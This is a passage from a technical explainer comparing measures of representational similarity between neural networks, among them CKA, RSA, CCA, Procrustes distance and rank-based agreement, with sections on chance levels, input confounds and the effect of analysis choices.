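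This also affects what error bars mean. For two deterministic networks and a fixed list of 200 images, the agreement score is exact for those images and has no sampling error. If the images are drawn at random from a larger collection, the score is an estimate for that collection, and resampling the images shows how far off it may be. Resampling a hand-picked set treats it as a random sample from an imagined population with the same balance of faces, animals, tools and houses, so the error bar is informative only if the researchers care about that population.

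## How does rank agreement differ from CKA and from measures that fit one model onto another?

Machine-learning researchers usually compare networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Other common measures fit one model's vectors onto the other's and score the fit. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most existing measures into these two families, those that compare matrices summarising each model and those that learn a mapping between units. Rank agreement is closer to the first family, but it discards the sizes of the similarities, so it responds to different changes in the data.

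### How CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of representations from models A and B, with one row for each of $N$ inputs. The most common version, linear CKA, takes three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every pair of inputs in each model. This gives two $N \times N$ kernel matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, however many units the models have.
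2. Centre each matrix. From every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form, $K_c = HKH$ with $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The effect is the same as moving the average representation to the origin.
3. Treat the two centred matrices as long lists of numbers and take the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (K_c)_{ij}(L_c)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K_c)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (L_c)_{ij}^2}}.$$

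CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose model A places three inputs on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and model B places them at 1, 1 and −2. Both sets already have a mean of 0. The numerator is $(1 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 + 0 \times (-2))^2 = 0$, so CKA is 0.

The numerator also equals, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in A and every unit in B. CKA therefore depends on which units are measured. This matters for brain recordings, which cover only some of a region's neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling neurons biases CKA, and that the usual corrections deal only with the limited number of stimuli.

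Other kernels can replace the inner product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, falls towards 0 as two points move apart, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and later work has mostly used the linear one.

### When CKA and RSA coincide

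Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that CKA equals a version of RSA under three conditions. The dissimilarities must come from the kernel through

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij},$$

one must centre the rows and columns of both RDMs, and one must compare the results by cosine similarity. For the linear kernel, $D_{ij}$ is the squared Euclidean distance.

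Centring removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along row $i$, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant down column $j$. This leaves $-2K_c$ for model A and $-2L_c$ for model B. The factors of −2 cancel in the cosine, so the cosine equals CKA.

In the three-input example, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in model A and 0, 9 and 9 in model B. Their cosine without centring is $18/54 = 1/3$, even though CKA is 0. Williams points out that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentred score below 1/3, so a reader who assumes the minimum is 0 would overestimate the similarity. The Pearson correlation of the same distances, which subtracts a single overall mean instead of centring rows and columns, is −1.

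The equivalence also holds for the RBF kernel, for which $D_{ij} = 2 - 2K_{ij}$. This dissimilarity rises with distance and then levels off, much as Lin's method treats all distances above a threshold as equal.

The proof does not cover rank-based RSA. Williams leaves out Spearman's correlation because it is difficult to analyse mathematically. When ranks replace the distances, an entry is no longer the sum of a row term, a column term and a kernel term, so the cancellation used in the proof fails. CKA and Spearman RSA can therefore give quite different results for the same two models.

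### Why directions of high variance dominate CKA

The principal components of a representation are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances of the components in A and B, and let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be lists of the inputs' positions along them, scaled to length 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

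Each match between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. A component with ten times the variance of another in both models therefore counts a hundred times as much.

For example, suppose model A has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1, so the small components hold half of the total variance. Model B keeps the large component but replaces the small ones with unrelated noise of the same variance. With many inputs, CKA is $100/110 \approx 0.91$, because it depends on the squares of the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this dependence and contrasts it with normalised Bures similarity, a relative of the Procrustes distance described below. That score depends on the variances themselves and would be 0.5 here.

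Small components can contain useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the reduced representation with the original and trained a simple classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from it. They counted a change as detectable once the measure rated it larger than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts:

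| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point (originally 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on an image network, ResNet-18, and puts CKA's threshold at 99%.

Kornblith and colleagues defend the emphasis on large components. Networks trained from different random starts tend to share their largest components, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along high-variance directions first. A component's size may therefore reflect its importance to the network. But Ding and colleagues found that deleting the small components removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over chance, so size reflects importance only partly.

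Ranking Euclidean distances does not solve the problem. In the example with eleven components, if the data are Gaussian, the squared distances in A and B also have a Pearson correlation of 0.91. The one large component accounts for most of the variation in the distances, so it has the most influence on their order.

### Fitting one model onto another

Linear regression predicts each unit in model A from a weighted sum of the units in model B. The score, $R^2$, is the share of A's variance that the predictions explain. Stretching or mixing B's units doesn't change the score, because the weights can adjust, but stretching one of A's units does, because that unit then makes up more of the variance to explain.

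Regression scores also depend on which model is used to predict the other. If B contains everything in A and more, B predicts A perfectly but A cannot fully predict B. In The Transmitter, Williams warns against treating regression scores as measures of similarity. A high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high geometric score means both organise the information in the same way.

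Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Since a correlation does not depend on scale, CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either model, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing.

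It makes sense for a similarity score to be unchanged by invertible linear maps, because the next layer of a network can undo any such map by changing its weights, so the map need not affect what the network computes. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score cannot distinguish between models when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. If the inputs' vectors are linearly independent in both models, some invertible linear map turns A's table of representations exactly into B's, so the score must be the same for every pair of models. With 1,000 images and 4,096 units, CCA would typically find a perfect match even between a trained network and an untrained one.

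Some variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA drops the smallest principal components before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the representation. Projection-weighted CCA can still be too sensitive to random initialization. Ding and colleagues used it to compare BERT models that differed only in their initialization, and found a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

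The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings B's points as close as possible to A's:

$$\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values. One usually centres both models first and scales each so that $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$, which puts the result between 0 and 2.

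If the models have different widths, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower model's representations or project both models' representations to the same number of dimensions. Khaous and Wisniewski use projection. The number of dimensions must be smaller than the number of inputs, and they treat it as a choice that can by itself affect the conclusion.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that Procrustes and CCA are the two ends of a range of measures. Rescaling every principal component to the same variance and then finding the best rotation gives the canonical correlations. Rescaling only partway gives measures between the two.

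The same work points out that dissimilarities based on CKA, RSA and CCA can violate the triangle inequality. Two networks may then both be close to a third yet far from each other, which causes problems when clustering thousands of networks. Procrustes distance satisfies the inequality, as do the arccosine of CKA and the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. Soares and colleagues prove that $1 - \mathrm{TSI}$ satisfies it too.

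### Which changes leave the scores the same?

The table shows whether a score stays the same when one model's representations or similarities change. The last two rows assume rankings by Euclidean distance or cosine.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Increasing function of the similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (and centred cosine RSA) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
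| RBF CKA | Yes | Yes, if the bandwidth is a fixed fraction of the median distance | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not use similarities |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalising | No | Does not use similarities |
| Regression of A on B | Yes | Yes | For B only | Does not use similarities |
| Within-anchor ranks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, even with a different function for each anchor |
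| Pooled ranks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with one function for all pairs |

Adding the same vector to every representation also leaves most of these scores unchanged, because the fitting measures and CKA centre the data, and Euclidean distances do not depend on the origin. Only rankings by cosine similarity can change, because moving the origin changes the angles between representations.

CCA and rank agreement are thus insensitive to different changes. Multiplying one of model B's units by 100 does not change CCA, but the nearest neighbours may be completely different. If B's similarities are the cubes of A's rather than equal to them, CKA changes but the rank scores do not.

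### Moving one cluster further away

Suppose model A arranges the data in two clusters, with any two points in the same cluster closer together than any two points in different clusters. Model B's arrangement is the same, except that one cluster is moved further from the other, at right angles to every direction in which points within a cluster differ. Distances within clusters stay the same, and by Pythagoras's theorem, every squared distance between the clusters grows by the same amount. The distances keep the same order, so the within-anchor and pooled rank scores are all exactly 1.

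What happens to CKA depends on how much of A's variance came from the gap. If a share $q$ of the points belongs to the cluster that moves, and the cluster centres in A are a distance $g$ apart, the gap contributes a variance of $q(1 - q)g^2$. With $\lambda_i$ for the variances of all of A's components, CKA approaches

$$\frac{q(1 - q)\,g^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

as the cluster moves away without limit. This is a rearranged form of a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, which holds for a move in any direction.

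Three invented cases show the range. In each, all distances within a cluster are almost exactly 1, which is possible when there are at least as many dimensions as points:

| Clusters in model A | Distance between points in different clusters | CKA after one cluster moves very far away | Rank scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points and 100 points | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 points and 100 points | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1 |
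| 999 points and 1 outlier | 2 | 0.22 | 1 |

CKA hardly changes when two large clusters were already far apart, because the gap between them dominates both models. It falls sharply when the gap was initially small or when few points move. The low score in the second row is defensible, because two clusters that nearly touched are now far apart. The low score in the third row is harder to defend, because 999 of the 1,000 points have not moved relative to one another.

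Davari and colleagues tested a case like the second row. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, and moved one cube in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2 with both the linear kernel and an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for the linear kernel.

Rank scores would fall in this experiment too. In so many dimensions, a gap of 1.1 is small compared with the random variation in distance. Before the move, a point from the anchor's own cube is closer to the anchor than a point from the other cube only about 56% of the time. After a long move, it always is. For a move of 50 units, TSI works out at about 0.67. Rankings can stay the same after a long move only if every point in the anchor's cluster was already closer to it than any point in the other cluster.

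In a second experiment, Davari and colleagues took a trained image classifier's last hidden layer representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved a subset of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther. Such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. Under the robustness bounds described earlier, one outlier cannot have a comparable effect on TSI.

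### Changing the score on purpose

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to those of the original network. The original classified 85.9% of images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version with high linear CKA between all layers and 85.4% for one with low linear CKA between all layers. In other versions, the grid of CKA values between layers looked like a Christmas tree or a sword, and accuracy was at least 85.3%.

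In the version of the network with high CKA between all layers, training had moved part of one class far from the other images. The training objective did not specify this shift, but it is the kind that the theorem describes.

Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never involve such shifts, so this does not mean that CKA scores are usually misleading. They worry mainly about models of unknown origin, such as downloaded ones, and they recommend using several measures together. Rank scores can also be changed deliberately, since the rescaling of a single unit described earlier can reorder Euclidean distances without affecting the outputs.

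Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the similarity rose, they tested whether a classifier could decode facts about the task from the adjusted noise, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. On one data set, the noise reached a CKA near 1 but still carried less of this information than the recordings.

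The score needed to recover 90% of the information also varied widely, from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures on a single data set. For the arccosine version of Procrustes, a score above 0.5 could be good on one data set, while another required more than 0.8. On the data set Cloos and colleagues examined, high Procrustes similarity guaranteed high CKA, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that these results depend partly on the optimisation method. A network trained on a real task also might not reach high CKA in the same way as optimised noise.

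### Kernels that look only at neighbours

One response to these faults is to use an RBF kernel with a small bandwidth, which stops distant points from influencing the kernel. In Davari and colleagues' experiment with the cubes, a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance left CKA unchanged. But the same setting made CKA worse at matching corresponding layers of different networks in Kornblith and colleagues' tests. RBF CKA also approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, so too large a bandwidth brings back the original problem.

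*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) tests two alternatives. kCKA keeps only the kernel entries for each point's $k$ nearest neighbours. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) also adjusts the scale separately for each anchor. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each of the anchor's distances, then chooses a bandwidth that makes the anchor's similarities add up to a fixed total. A cosine of 0.8 in a crowded region and one of 0.5 in a sparse region can therefore count equally, as they can in a within-anchor ranking. Unlike a ranking, MKA keeps some information about the size of the gaps between similarities.

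When Islam and colleagues moved one of two clusters away from the other, MKA and kCKA settled at a fairly high value while CKA fell. MKA also depended less than kCKA on the choice of $k$. On a wider set of tests, MKA did best for image models, but ordinary CKA did best for language models. Because MKA and kCKA restrict the kernel to neighbours, they give little information about how clusters lie relative to one another, as is also true of the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

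### What ranks lose

Rank scores do not distinguish a near-tie from a large gap. In the second row of the cluster table, points in different clusters are only 1% further apart in model A than points in the same cluster. A little noise would mix the clusters in model A but not in model B, yet every rank score is 1. This difference matters when flagging duplicates by a distance cut-off or building a classifier with a wide margin between classes.

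Near-ties can also make two models look less alike on rank measures than they are. In the earlier example with four photographs, swapping distances that differed by about 1% lowered the pooled rho to 0.83 and QSI to 0 but left linear CKA above 0.999. If differences of 1% are only noise, CKA gives the more sensible result.

Using both kinds of score can help locate a disagreement. High rank agreement with low CKA suggests that the models differ in the size of some gaps or in the position of a few remote points. Low rank agreement with high CKA suggests that they share a coarse layout but differ in detail. For example, if the data form two tight, distant clusters of equal size and model B shuffles the points within each cluster, CKA stays close to 1, while TSI falls to about 0.75.

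## How much do chance, the choice of data and the procedure affect the score?

Suppose two models have a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.12. To judge whether that is high, we need to know what unrelated models would score on the same inputs. We also need to know how much of the agreement comes from the inputs themselves, because even untrained networks may represent the same photographs as similar. The score also depends on the procedure, and an equally reasonable analysis might have given a different one.

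### Shuffling the inputs

A permutation null estimates what chance alone would produce:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle which input goes with which in model B, so that A's vector for the cat may now be paired with B's vector for a lorry.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the original score with the shuffled ones.

Shuffling does not change the distances within either model, so any clusters and outliers remain. The shuffled scores therefore show what two models with these geometries would score if they were unrelated.

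If $b$ of $K$ shuffled scores are at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(1 + b)/(K + 1)$. The added 1 counts the original matching, so the p-value is never 0. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compares representations of text and video, uses 1,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. A strict (Bonferroni) correction for its 32 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0016, and hence at least 639 shuffles, so 1,000 is enough.

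Weak agreement can still give a small p-value, so Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also rescale the score $s$. They find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then report $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$. With $s = 0.12$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the result is 0.10. They use this method to re-examine earlier findings that wider and deeper networks are more alike.

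RSA requires shuffling the rows and columns of an RDM together. Shuffling its entries separately would treat the 499,500 distances among 1,000 inputs as independent, so the shuffled scores would vary too little. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, shuffles rows and columns together 10,000 times for each pair of matrices.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. With 32 layers in one model and 42 in the other, there are 1,344 pairs, and about 67 would pass a 5% test by chance. Researchers can correct for this by also taking the best match in every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this with 500 shuffles per pair of models, applying the same shuffle to all layers of the second model. Shuffling each layer separately would ignore the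 resemblance between neighbouring layers and make the test too strict.

Free shuffling gives a misleading chance level if the inputs come in groups. Suppose the data are ten frames from each of 100 videos, and both models place frames from the same video closer to each other than to any other frames. Nine of each frame's ten nearest neighbours are then the same in both models, so the score is at least 0.9, while the chance level from free shuffling is about 0.01. But the models may agree only on which frames belong together. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. If we shuffle whole videos and keep their frames together, the chance level here rises to about 0.9.

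### Chance and the number of neighbours

Randomly shuffling the items in one model gives a mutual nearest-neighbour score of $k/(N-1)$ on average, whatever the two geometries look like. The shuffle is equally likely to match a neighbour pair in model A with any ordered pair in model B, and a fraction $k/(N-1)$ of the ordered pairs in B are neighbour pairs. With $k = 10$ and $N = 1{,}024$, this chance level is 0.98%.

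The shuffled scores also vary very little. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* uses 2,048 texts and $k = 10$, for which the chance level is 0.49%. If the anchors were independent, which is only approximately true, the standard deviation would be about 0.05 percentage points. A score of 1% would then be ten standard deviations above chance, even though the models would share only one neighbour for every ten anchors. With this many inputs, almost any shared feature will produce a statistically significant score.

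Without ties, TSI and the within-anchor rho have chance levels of 1/2 and 0 for any sample size. CKA's chance level instead rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 Gaussian vectors with 1,000 entries each have a linear CKA of about 0.5.

Subtracting the chance level does not make neighbour scores from different sample sizes comparable. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of about 1,000 points but the closest 0.001% of a million. Suppose two models agree on which 1% of the data is closest to each anchor, but order the points within that 1% independently:

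| Other points in the sample | Score with $k = 10$ | Chance level | Score with $k$ = 1% of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The score for $k = 10$ falls from 1 to 0.01 although neither model has changed. With a larger sample, the score depends on finer distinctions, and these models do not agree on them. This makes it harder to interpret *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which extends a comparison of image and text models from 1,024 samples to a million.

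*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) sets $k$ to 1% of the sample size, which keeps the chance level near 1% and the relative size of the neighbourhoods constant. But 1% of a million is 10,000 points, far more search results than anyone would read. A fixed $k$ suits testing whether two models agree on the top results, if the test collection is as large as the one people will search.

### The same models on different data

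Even with a very large sample and no chance agreement, a score describes two models on one data distribution. Suppose both models keep pets and X-rays far apart but order the images within each group independently. TSI is 0.5 on either group alone. It is 0.75 on an equal mixture, because half of all triplets compare a pet with an X-ray and the models agree on all of those. If 90% of the images are pets, it is 0.59.

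Real models show similar effects. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* compares 24 language models and finds that, on web text, a layer is usually most similar to the layer at about the same relative depth in another model. This pattern disappears on random strings of 100 characters, where early and late layers of different models all resemble one another but middle layers do not.

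The same paper compares the language model Gemma-2-9B with a version trained further to follow instructions. The two are similar at every depth on web text, but their later layers are much less similar on prompts that contain instructions. Someone who tested only web text could conclude that the extra training had hardly changed the representations.

Changes in the score matter less if we only want to know which models are most alike. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, tested inputs unlike the training data and inputs from only a small part of it, such as a single class. The scores changed, but the order, such as whether model A or model C is closer to model B, changed little for what they call "reasonable datasets".

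*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tests this on a larger scale, with 64 image models and 23 data sets. It computes linear CKA for all pairs of models on each data set, then correlates these values between every two data sets. The correlation averages 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If the values were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.756 would mean that two randomly chosen pairs of models are in the same order on both data sets about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

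The order was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, for instance by matching two altered versions of the same image. It was least stable between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text. Data sets of varied everyday photographs mostly gave similar orders. The orders from aircraft photographs and two sets of medical images matched almost none of the others. A ranking of models based on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence about how they compare on medical images.

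The average correlation of 0.756 is compatible with the study's conclusion that similarities rarely transfer between data sets. A correlation does not depend on the level or spread of the values, so CKA scores can change a great deal while mostly keeping their order. Scores in the middle of the range varied most. The trends were similar with a local version of CKA and with Spearman RSA, so they do not depend on linear CKA's emphasis on large components.

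### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Two models can agree far more than chance without having learned anything in common. Suppose each model is a single untrained layer that multiplies the pixels by a matrix $W$ of independent Gaussian weights, with mean 0 and variance $1/m$ for $m$ units. For any two images $x$ and $y$,

$$E\,\|Wx - Wy\|^2 = \|x - y\|^2,$$

and the relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$, or about 4.5% with 1,000 units. Both layers nearly preserve the distances between the images' pixels, so they order the images in nearly the same way. A permutation test would detect this agreement easily, because shuffling breaks it. The test rules out coincidence but cannot separate learned similarity from similarity already present in the inputs.

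Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, use ResNet-18 to demonstrate the problem. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10. With so few images, chance may also have raised both values.

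Text has simple features too. The random strings in the language-model study have no meaning, but in early and late layers a string's neighbours are mostly strings with the same last few characters. With an alphabet of 94 letters, digits and punctuation marks, about 22 of the 2,047 other strings share a given string's last character. If each model's ten nearest neighbours were a random ten of these, two models would share nearly half of their neighbours, about 100 times the chance level.

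The study found something similar in ordinary text. For an article about ice climbing, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a layer of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten nearest neighbours. These seven texts seemed unrelated, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two later layers shared six of ten neighbours, none of which were among the first seven, and the study found no such feature in those six.

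#### Removing input similarity

Cui and colleagues correct for the inputs by regression. Let $K_0$ be the matrix of similarities between the raw inputs and $K$ the matrix for a model's layer. They find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits $K$ and subtract it:

$$K' = K - \alpha K_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} (K_0)_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K_0)_{ij}^2}.$$

They do the same for the other model and compare what remains. For CKA, they also remove negative eigenvalues to keep the kernel valid. For RSA, they subtract distances between inputs from distances between representations and then use Spearman's rho. After the correction, CKA falls from 0.99 to 0.43 for the random networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained pair now scores as more similar than the random pair.

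In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of trained ones. In each trained pair, one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. They counted how many trained pairs scored above the 95% range of the random pairs. Averaged over the networks' blocks of layers, this share rose from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. No measure separated the groups in the four deepest blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may really differ there because the two data sets contain different classes.

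The correction removes everything that pixel similarity predicts, including things the models may have learned. If two classifiers group sunflowers together partly because the flowers are yellow, the correction removes some of their real agreement. It also removes an advantage of using ranks, because applying an increasing function to a model's distances can change the corrected RSA score. This happens because the correction subtracts a multiple of the input distances, and the order of the results depends on the sizes of the model's distances.

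#### Comparing with simple alternatives

Instead of correcting the score, one can report the same score for untrained models and simple features. If two trained image models score 0.12 and untrained copies of them score 0.10, training isn't needed to explain most of the agreement. For text, ranking by shared words is a useful comparison.

Khaous and Wisniewski, in their October 2026 study, use such controls for 27 representations of speech. They ask how well each one reproduces the known arrangement of vowels, which they calculate from two resonances of the vocal tract. This differs from comparing two models, but the controls work the same way. The scores are Spearman correlations between two RDMs, with the median taken over 15 languages:

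| Representations | Median score |
|---|---|
| 8 trained speech and audio models | 0.900 |
| 3 sets of standard sound features, with no learning | 0.854 |
| 4 neural audio compressors | 0.842 |
| Direct measurements of four resonances | 0.757 |
| 9 untrained networks | 0.502 |
| An image model shown pictures of the sound, in 2 versions | 0.330 |

Standard sound features score 0.85 without any training, so a score of 0.90 is only slightly better. The trained models' advantage over these features is 9.4% of the distance between the untrained networks' score and a perfect score.

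Models that we expect to agree can also serve as controls. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) interprets the scores between image and text models by comparing them with scores from models trained to match images to text and from pairs of models of the same type.

### Choices made during the analysis

Khaous and Wisniewski also test in several ways whether trained models reproduce the vowel arrangement better than standard sound features do. The choice of measure had little effect on the overall ranking of the 27 representations. Rankings by RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.97. This agreement is partly due to the untrained networks, which score so low that any measure would put them near the bottom. Among the 16 representations left after removing the controls, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91, and for English alone the lowest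 was 0.64.

The trained models' advantage was 0.047 under RSA, 0.029 under CKA and 0.012 under Procrustes. These figures are hard to compare directly because each measure gives untrained networks a different score. As a share of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score, the advantages are 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7%.

The choice of distance had a larger effect on the finer question of whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowel categories. The study tested this in five set-ups that varied the number of dimensions kept and which numbers of categories were included. Switching between Euclidean and cosine distance changed the answer in four of the five, twice from no to yes and twice from yes to no. In all four, the 95% intervals for the two distances do not overlap, so the changes are more than small shifts across a significance threshold.

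The choice of vowels also affected the score. The study drew 500 random sets of five from the 28 English vowel categories in its data. One trained model's average advantage over one set of sound features was 0.0545, but this advantage differed by 0.146 on average between two draws. If the results were normally distributed, the sound features would do better in about 35% of draws. With sets of 20 categories, the spread was much smaller, partly because any two such sets must share at least 12.

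Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A coarse grouping can therefore make an untrained network look closer to a trained one.

The study puts its choices on one scale, as the change in the trained models' advantage. The advantage itself is 9.4% on this scale:

| Choice | Change in the advantage | 95% interval |
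|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to include (25th and 75th percentile draws) | 10.7% | 9.5 to 12.1 |
| Whether to drop vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds | 8.6% | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| 28 or 12 English categories | 8.3% | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance | 7.2% | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Best layer or a fixed relative depth | −4.9% | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| 2 or 10 dimensions in Procrustes | −4.2% | −18.5 to 8.5 |
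| Mean or median within a category | 0.8% | −2.5 to 4.0 |

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what is compared matters more than how it is compared, and that the selection of vowels is the only choice that clearly stands out. The table supports this only weakly. The interval for the selection of vowels lies entirely inside the interval for dropping short ones. It is also narrow because it comes from repeated draws within English, while several of the others reflect differences between 15 languages. The selection of vowels clearly can change the result, but the evidence does not show that it matters more than the choice of distance.

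Choosing the best layer favours deep models, because a set of sound features has only one layer. The study estimates that this advantage accounts for 46% of the trained models' margin. In a test on computer-generated images of simple shapes, raw pixels beat all three trained image models when every model used the same relative depth, but only two of them when each used its best layer.

The ranking of models was more stable than the scores, with correlations above 0.92 between rankings when the distance or the minimum vowel length changed. With only five vowels, the correlation between the rankings from two draws fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 without the controls. The ranking of the 15 languages by score was much less stable, with a correlation of only 0.43 when the distance changed.

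Numerical precision can also affect ranks. In some untrained networks and late layers, the vectors point in almost the same direction, and the smallest cosine distances are around one millionth. Khaous and Wisniewski first computed these distances in single precision, so rounding errors determined their order. Switching to double precision raised one layer's score from 0.794 to 0.891, but the scores of the layers they report changed by at most 0.007.

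### What to report with a score

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing every category in the comparison, because four summary statistics of the vowel sets explained only about 10% of the variation in their results. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different rules for excluding inputs. Across the 15 languages, the bias that a rule introduced into the mix of vowels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the rule's effect on the comparison, although they had expected the bias to predict that effect.

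A score for two language models could come with the following details. All the values are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Models, layers and how they were chosen | Layer 20 of 40 in A and layer 24 of 48 in B, fixed in advance at half depth; last token of each text |
| Inputs and exclusions | 2,048 texts drawn at random from a named web collection, without duplicates or texts under 50 words |
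| Similarity function and ties | Cosine in double precision; no ties |
| Score and its settings | Mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$: 0.12 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval from resampling whole texts: 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Chance level | Mean of 1,000 shuffles: 0.005; highest: 0.007 |
| Controls | Untrained copies of A and B: 0.03; A against a ranking by shared words: 0.06 |
| Other reasonable choices | Euclidean distance: 0.10; short texts included: 0.14 |

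## Do real models' similarity rankings agree, and are they converging?

Image models and text models share nearest neighbours far more often than they would by chance. In the first large comparison, the highest score was 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. Some researchers see this as an early stage of convergence on a common representation of the world. Others think the models agree about broad categories and may never get much closer.

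### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows.

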